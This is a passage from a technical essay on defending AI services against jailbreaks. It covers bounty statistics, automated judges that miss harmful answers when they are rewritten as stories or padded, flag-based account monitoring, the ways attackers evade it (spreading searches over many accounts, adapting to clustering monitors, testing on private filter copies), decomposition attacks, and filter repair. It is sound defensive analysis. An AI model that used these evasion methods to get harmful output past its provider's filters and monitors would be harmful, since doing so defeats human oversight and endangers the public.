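All four intervals overlap, but this doesn't prove that the systems are equally strong, so a direct comparison is more useful. Together, the separate classifiers and the cascade with a probe had 14 vulnerabilities, and 22% of their combined queries went to the cascade. If the two were equally strong, the cascade would have one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The same comparison for the exchange classifier gives about 25%.

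Together, the three newer systems, which all judge the answer along with the conversation, had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate matched that of the separate classifiers, a result at least this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer approach helps, though choosing to combine the systems after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it is.

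Queries in a search also aren't independent. A tester may send thousands of them to refine one idea, then find several related vulnerabilities in quick succession. Because of this clustering, the intervals understate the real uncertainty. A better analysis would treat each tester, rather than each query, as the unit. The later campaigns also tested different models, replaced four of the eight questions and paid more for universal jailbreaks.

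The newer systems also did better on the campaigns' other measures. Fewer attacks got them to answer all eight questions, and they refused less real traffic. The first vulnerability in the cascade with a probe took longer to find than the first in any other system. But these measures come from the same campaigns, so they aren't independent confirmation.

The campaigns also provide little evidence about attackers with better tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automated search method got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

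### When the judge makes the same mistake as the filter

Large tests usually use an automated judge, either an LLM or a trained classifier, to score the answers. The judge scores only answers that the filter has released, so its accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy in the test. Suppose a service releases 60 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts because their form caused the filter to miss them. If the judge has the same weakness and misses 48 of them, the measured success rate is 1.2% instead of 6%. If the defender used the same model, input and threshold for the filter and the judge, the test would record no successes.

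In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges, some of which developers also use as filters. They used 100 answers, half of them harmful, and compared the judges' labels before and after another model rewrote the answers as stories. Human annotators gave both versions the same labels, but the judges didn't. The share of harmful answers missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but flagged more harmless ones.

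The researchers then added harmless text to the answers and left the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, went from missing 2% of the harmful ones to missing all of them. The researchers edited the answers themselves, so they didn't show that a jailbreak could get a generator to write such answers. But if one could, a service with WildGuard as its filter would release the answers, and a test with WildGuard as its judge would record no successful attacks.

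Judges can also make attacks look more successful than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as successful jailbreaks and found only 1,437 harmful, about 22% (the paper prints this percentage the wrong way round). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this. For one judge, on answers from a Llama model, the chance of ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack.

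Extra attempts make a false success more likely, because a search usually stops at the first answer the judge flags. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that sampled the most answers had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives. Bayoumi and colleagues used a single classifier to decide when to stop, so some of the increase between their fixed and adaptive tests may be scoring error.

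### Checking the judge

Judges do much better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which compares six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best method, JADES, splits each forbidden request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other. Methods that ask a model for an overall verdict did worse.

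The choice of answers probably explains much of the conflict with *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The same HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time on one of Mu's sets, but did little better than chance on answers that another judge had already flagged, which are harder because most of the obvious refusals have been removed. A defender's own results will usually fall between these extremes, so the defender has to measure the judge's accuracy on answers that the tested service released. Scores from a judge's own developers also need checking. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy for its method on its own benchmark, but JADES did better on the same answers when Mu gave both methods the same underlying model.

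People should therefore label a random sample of the released answers, including some that the judge called harmless. Timm and colleagues did this for 600 attempts. Their scoring system wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of successful ones. With these two rates, a defender can correct a reported success rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}}.$$

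Correcting for the judge's errors raises a reported success rate of 20% to about 24%. A reported rate of 2% is lower than the judge's false positive rate, so the test can't distinguish it from zero. This is a serious problem when testing strong filters, because real successes are rare. People then need to review every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

Missed successes also make it harder for a jailbreak to reach the FAR.AI study's 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the scoring system missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of the questions would score about 69%. In biology, where the system missed 33% of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. The misses can't have been that even, because the study found universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker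 evidence that none exists than finding none in cybersecurity, where the system missed 11.4% of successes.

Using several judges has limited benefit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Their disagreements are more useful for deciding which answers people should check. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three models to label answers for a Chinese safety benchmark. Human experts checked 20% of the answers on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those with three different labels. Checking some unanimous answers can catch mistakes that all three models share. The researchers then tested seven other judges on the benchmark, and none had both the fewest misses and the fewest false positives.

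The judge should also apply the same policy as the filter. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed a verdict when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their built-in one. A defender can check whether a judge follows the written policy by giving it pairs of answers, one that the policy allows and one that it prohibits.

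Even an accurate verdict on harmfulness doesn't show whether the answer would work. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged willingness to help, not technical accuracy, and those in the FAR.AI study weren't subject experts. A defender can measure usefulness by putting harmless questions with known answers through the same jailbreak, as Cunningham and colleagues did to see how much usefulness the attacker loses through disguise. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced this kind of test earlier, using models trained to refuse harmless questions about subjects such as biology and mathematics. The "tax" is the accuracy that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it.

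Zhu and colleagues measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. For each jailbreak, the researchers kept the best of ten ways of asking, as a persistent attacker would. The loss may be greater on longer work, since a preliminary test on one multi-step task found an average loss of 40%. But a defender shouldn't treat an answer that gets past the filter as harmless just because the jailbreak was complicated.

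## Monitoring accounts and repairing the filter after a break

A finished two-target attack passes the filter, so the service records what looks like an ordinary exchange. But finding one usually takes many failed tries, and the filter flags some of them. A provider that counts these flags can sometimes stop attackers before they find an attack that works.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that an automated attack defeated leading classifiers but triggered many flags during its search. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. The researchers tested OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans. The Institute notes that repeated flags would probably have led to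 a ban on ordinary accounts.

### How many flags a search leaves

If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and the filter flags 60% of them, the attacker gets 6,000 flags. Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and at that rate a harmless user who makes 2,000 requests can expect about one flag.

The provider might review any account with ten or more flags. If harmless flags occur independently, their number $X$ for this user roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so

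$$P(X \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!} \approx 0.0000001.$$

Among a million such users, the rule would probably pick out nobody by mistake. The attacker would reach ten flags after about 17 tries.

Real users differ more than this. If the filter flags 2% of a toxicologist's requests, 2,000 requests produce 40 flags. A company that sends two million harmless requests through one account would get about 1,000 flags, even at a rate of 0.05%. The monitor should therefore track the share of requests flagged as well as the count, and business customers should send a separate identifier for each of their own users.

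The 60% flag rate is an assumption, and a careful attacker may trigger flags on far fewer tries, perhaps 5%. The table shows the average number of flags per account at both rates when an attacker splits 10,000 tries equally among accounts.

| Accounts | Tries per account | Flags per account at 60% | Flags per account at 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 5 |
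| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

With 100 accounts, the attacker still stands out at the higher rate, because a harmless user who makes 100 requests averages only 0.05 flags. At the lower rate, the average account has half the flags needed for a review. With 10,000 accounts, no account has more than one flag, and many harmless users also have one.

Even a simple rule makes the search more expensive. To keep each account at nine flags or fewer at the 60% rate, the attacker needs about 670 accounts, which adds over $3,300 if each costs $5 to set up. Hiding which layer blocked a request also helps, because it makes the search longer and so produces more flags.

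### Linking accounts

The provider can add up the flags from 100 accounts only if it recognizes that the accounts belong together. It can compare payment details, phone numbers, devices and network addresses, or require an identity document. Stricter checks make new accounts harder to get, but they also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Determined attackers may still get through. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around Anthropic's regional access controls.

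Links between accounts can also be wrong. Students in one laboratory may share a network address, and if the provider treats them as one person, it can combine their occasional flags and falsely accuse them. The provider should therefore give weak links, such as a shared address, less weight than a shared payment card, and have a person review the evidence before banning anyone.

Monitoring requires the provider to keep data for at least as long as an attacker's search might last. If an attacker spreads attempts over three weeks and the provider deletes its records after one week, the monitor never has more than about a third of the flags. A record of each flag's time, category and account is enough to count flags, and keeping it is less intrusive than keeping the conversation itself.

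Providers can also link requests by content, without knowing who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in real time. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews the evidence together.

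Brown and colleagues designed the new monitor to catch cyberattacks split into innocent-looking tasks across several accounts. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught such attacks only about 20% of the time. The new monitor caught them about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. During two months of hostile testing, they found that it also caught standard jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts. But the traffic was simulated, with at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large service would have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic.

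### When attackers adapt to the monitor

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor based on the same design against automated searches. When a filter checked each request separately, two existing attacks got past it on 77% and 80% of the harmful tasks. Adding the monitor reduced these rates to 0% and 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of the tasks. The monitor failed to group the requests from some of these adapted attacks, and it grouped the requests from others correctly but classified the group as harmless.

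The tests covered 35 tasks and checked only whether the defense let a request through, not whether a generator would have answered it. Sabolić and colleagues built their defenses from prompted general-purpose models, and a trained classifier might do better. Their monitor had no account information, so the tests don't show how well it would work alongside flag counts and identity checks.

The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the filter alone. Once it judged a group harmful, it blocked every later request that joined the group, whoever sent it. An attacker could exploit this to get ordinary topics blocked. With 250 requests, about 0.1% of all traffic, Sabolić and colleagues raised the false positive rate by about five percentage points. A provider could reduce this damage by sending requests in a suspicious group to a stronger filter instead of blocking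 them all.

Monitoring is harder still when an attacker divides a harmful project into permissible requests, because the filter may not flag any of them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no analysis of the requests can reliably detect such an attack if they come from accounts the service can't link. For example, three accounts that each ask for one piece of a harmful project may belong to three strangers with innocent purposes, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere, and everything the service can observe is the same in both cases.

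Sun and colleagues then tried ten monitoring policies on 91 divided tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed a policy to block up to 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy, even one with an exact record of which piece of a task each request supplied, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. The researchers conclude that a defender needs more, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

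### Searches the provider can't see

Flag counts don't help if the attacker searches for an attack on a private copy of the filter. The failed tries then happen on the attacker's own computers, and the provider sees only the finished attack. An attacker can get a copy if the provider has released the filter openly or someone has stolen it. A similar public model can also work if it makes the same mistakes.

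An attack developed on a copy may not work on the real service, so the attacker may still need some live tries. If one in ten copied attacks works, the attacker needs ten tries on average. Even if the filter flags all nine failures, the account stays below the ten-flag limit. Sabolić and colleagues prepared part of one attack on a substitute for the model that judged groups, and it worked against the real model on every task. This was an easy case for the attacker because the substitute had the same purpose as the real model, though its instructions were different.

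A provider that sells its filter as a moderation service can at least monitor that service's customers and compare their requests with traffic on its chat service. If it has released the filter's weights, it has no record of the requests people run through their own copies. The best protection is to use a different filter in production.

### The repair sequence

Some attacks will succeed before any monitor notices. The provider then has to repair the filter without making it much worse for everyone else.

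1. **Confirm the break.** The team reproduces the attack on the exact generator, filter and threshold that were in use. Someone who knows the subject checks that the released answer really contains forbidden content, because automated judges often report false successes.
2. **Find the weakness.** The team runs the filter again on altered copies of the saved exchange. If the filter flags the answer once they remove text addressed to it, the answer was instructing the filter. If it flags only a plain-language version, it couldn't interpret the original. If it flags the harmful passage on its own, the surrounding text was hiding it. Sometimes the filter did flag the answer and the surrounding software released it anyway, in which case retraining is pointless.
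3. **Search past traffic.** Other people may have used the same method. The team runs a detector for it over stored exchanges and reviews the accounts it finds. This is where short retention hurts most. A successful attack usually passed without a flag, so a provider that stores only flagged exchanges has nothing useful to search.
4. **Change the threshold or retrain.** A new threshold takes effect at once, but it helps only if the attack scored just below the old one. If the threshold is 0.5 and the attack scored 0.48, a small change will catch it. If it scored 0.02, the filter would have to block almost everything. Retraining takes longer and can teach the filter to recognize the method, but it can't supply context that the filter never receives.
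5. **Recheck harmless traffic.** The team measures false positives on fresh samples, especially from people whose work resembles the attack. Anthropic's repair for Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests than before.
6. **Retest variants.** People who didn't prepare the training data try to adapt the attack to the repaired filter. The team also reruns older attacks, since new training can undo an earlier repair.

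Until the repair is ready, the provider can send suspicious cases to a stronger filter or withhold the affected kind of answer.

### How well retraining works

Retraining a filter can work with very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, and the researchers trained an input filter on these and on harmless requests. They then reset the filter's threshold to keep the original refusal rate. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the filter hadn't seen.

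Protection was much weaker against variants than against known strategies. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so an attacker who could test the repaired filter would probably do better. The experiment also used older models and assumed that the provider had already found a successful attack. Automatically written text-matching rules worked well on the original strategies but much less well on variants, so they are better as a temporary repair than a permanent one.

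The Chinese security company Sangfor has used a similar process in a commercial filter since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system keeps mainly those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about. The system trains each new version from the original base model on all the data kept so far, so staff can discard a bad update. The new version goes into use only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and no score on an earlier threat falls by more than five points.

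An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

Some updates also reduced false positives. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but flagged 67% of harmless ones. The updated version caught about as many harmful requests and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues drew the test cases from real traffic but didn't have attackers adapt to each new version. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the study didn't test repairs for long conversations.

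Retraining a filter quickly depends on noticing the new threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual prompts and learns from them, reaching its best protection after a median of two update steps. When Ming and colleagues tried this method on six new threats, its detector missed two completely because both were new kinds of harmful content in ordinary language, so the prompts didn't seem unusual. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

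### Paying people to report breaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report breaks before other people exploit them. Each confirmed report can start a repair, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one good example may be enough to make it. But as a filter improves, reports become rare. In about 1,700 hours of testing, Anthropic's paid testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in its cascade with a probe. Anthropic has suggested using automated attacks to produce more training data.

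A provider can also use a bounty to calibrate its account monitor. It knows which accounts belong to testers, so it can measure how many flags a real search for a jailbreak triggers and how early a review would have caught it. Testers usually need protection from bans to do their work, so the provider should record each ban it would have imposed but not enforce it. Without this record, the bounty measures only the filter and may understate how hard the complete service is to attack.

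Bounties also have limits. Participants try the methods they know within the program's rules, and experts outside Anthropic's program have broken a filter that the program's paid testers couldn't. A month with few reports may also mean that the rewards are too low.

### Restricting release when the filter is too weak

If a provider can't make the filter strong enough in time, it can limit who uses the model or delay its release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's reason, that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause lasts until those classifiers improve.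 Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Delay makes the most sense where one success could do great harm. A provider can repair a filter within a day, but it can't take back an answer that someone has already copied. More capable models also tend to lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so the same gap in a filter is more dangerous with a stronger model.

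Pauses and restrictions mostly hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A general pause keeps a new model from programmers and students as well as attackers, and the attackers may switch to a competitor's product. Narrower restrictions affect fewer people but can be hard on them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted several cases of biological research with Claude, although it couldn't determine whether the work was legitimate. Some of the scientists involved may have lost a useful tool because they couldn't prove their intentions.

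Biologists whose requests were blocked had reason to complain about Fable 5's original filters too. The August update eliminated most cases in which the filters sent biology-related requests to a weaker model. If the new filter still catches harmful requests as well as the company says, those handovers were unnecessary.

Vetted access can spare some of these users. A provider could check a hospital laboratory's identity and purpose, then give it fewer restrictions while keeping the stricter filter for everyone else. But this favors people at established institutions over independent researchers, and a stolen or dishonestly obtained account would give an attacker the same privileges. The provider should keep monitoring vetted accounts and give everyone else a way to appeal to a person who can restore access.
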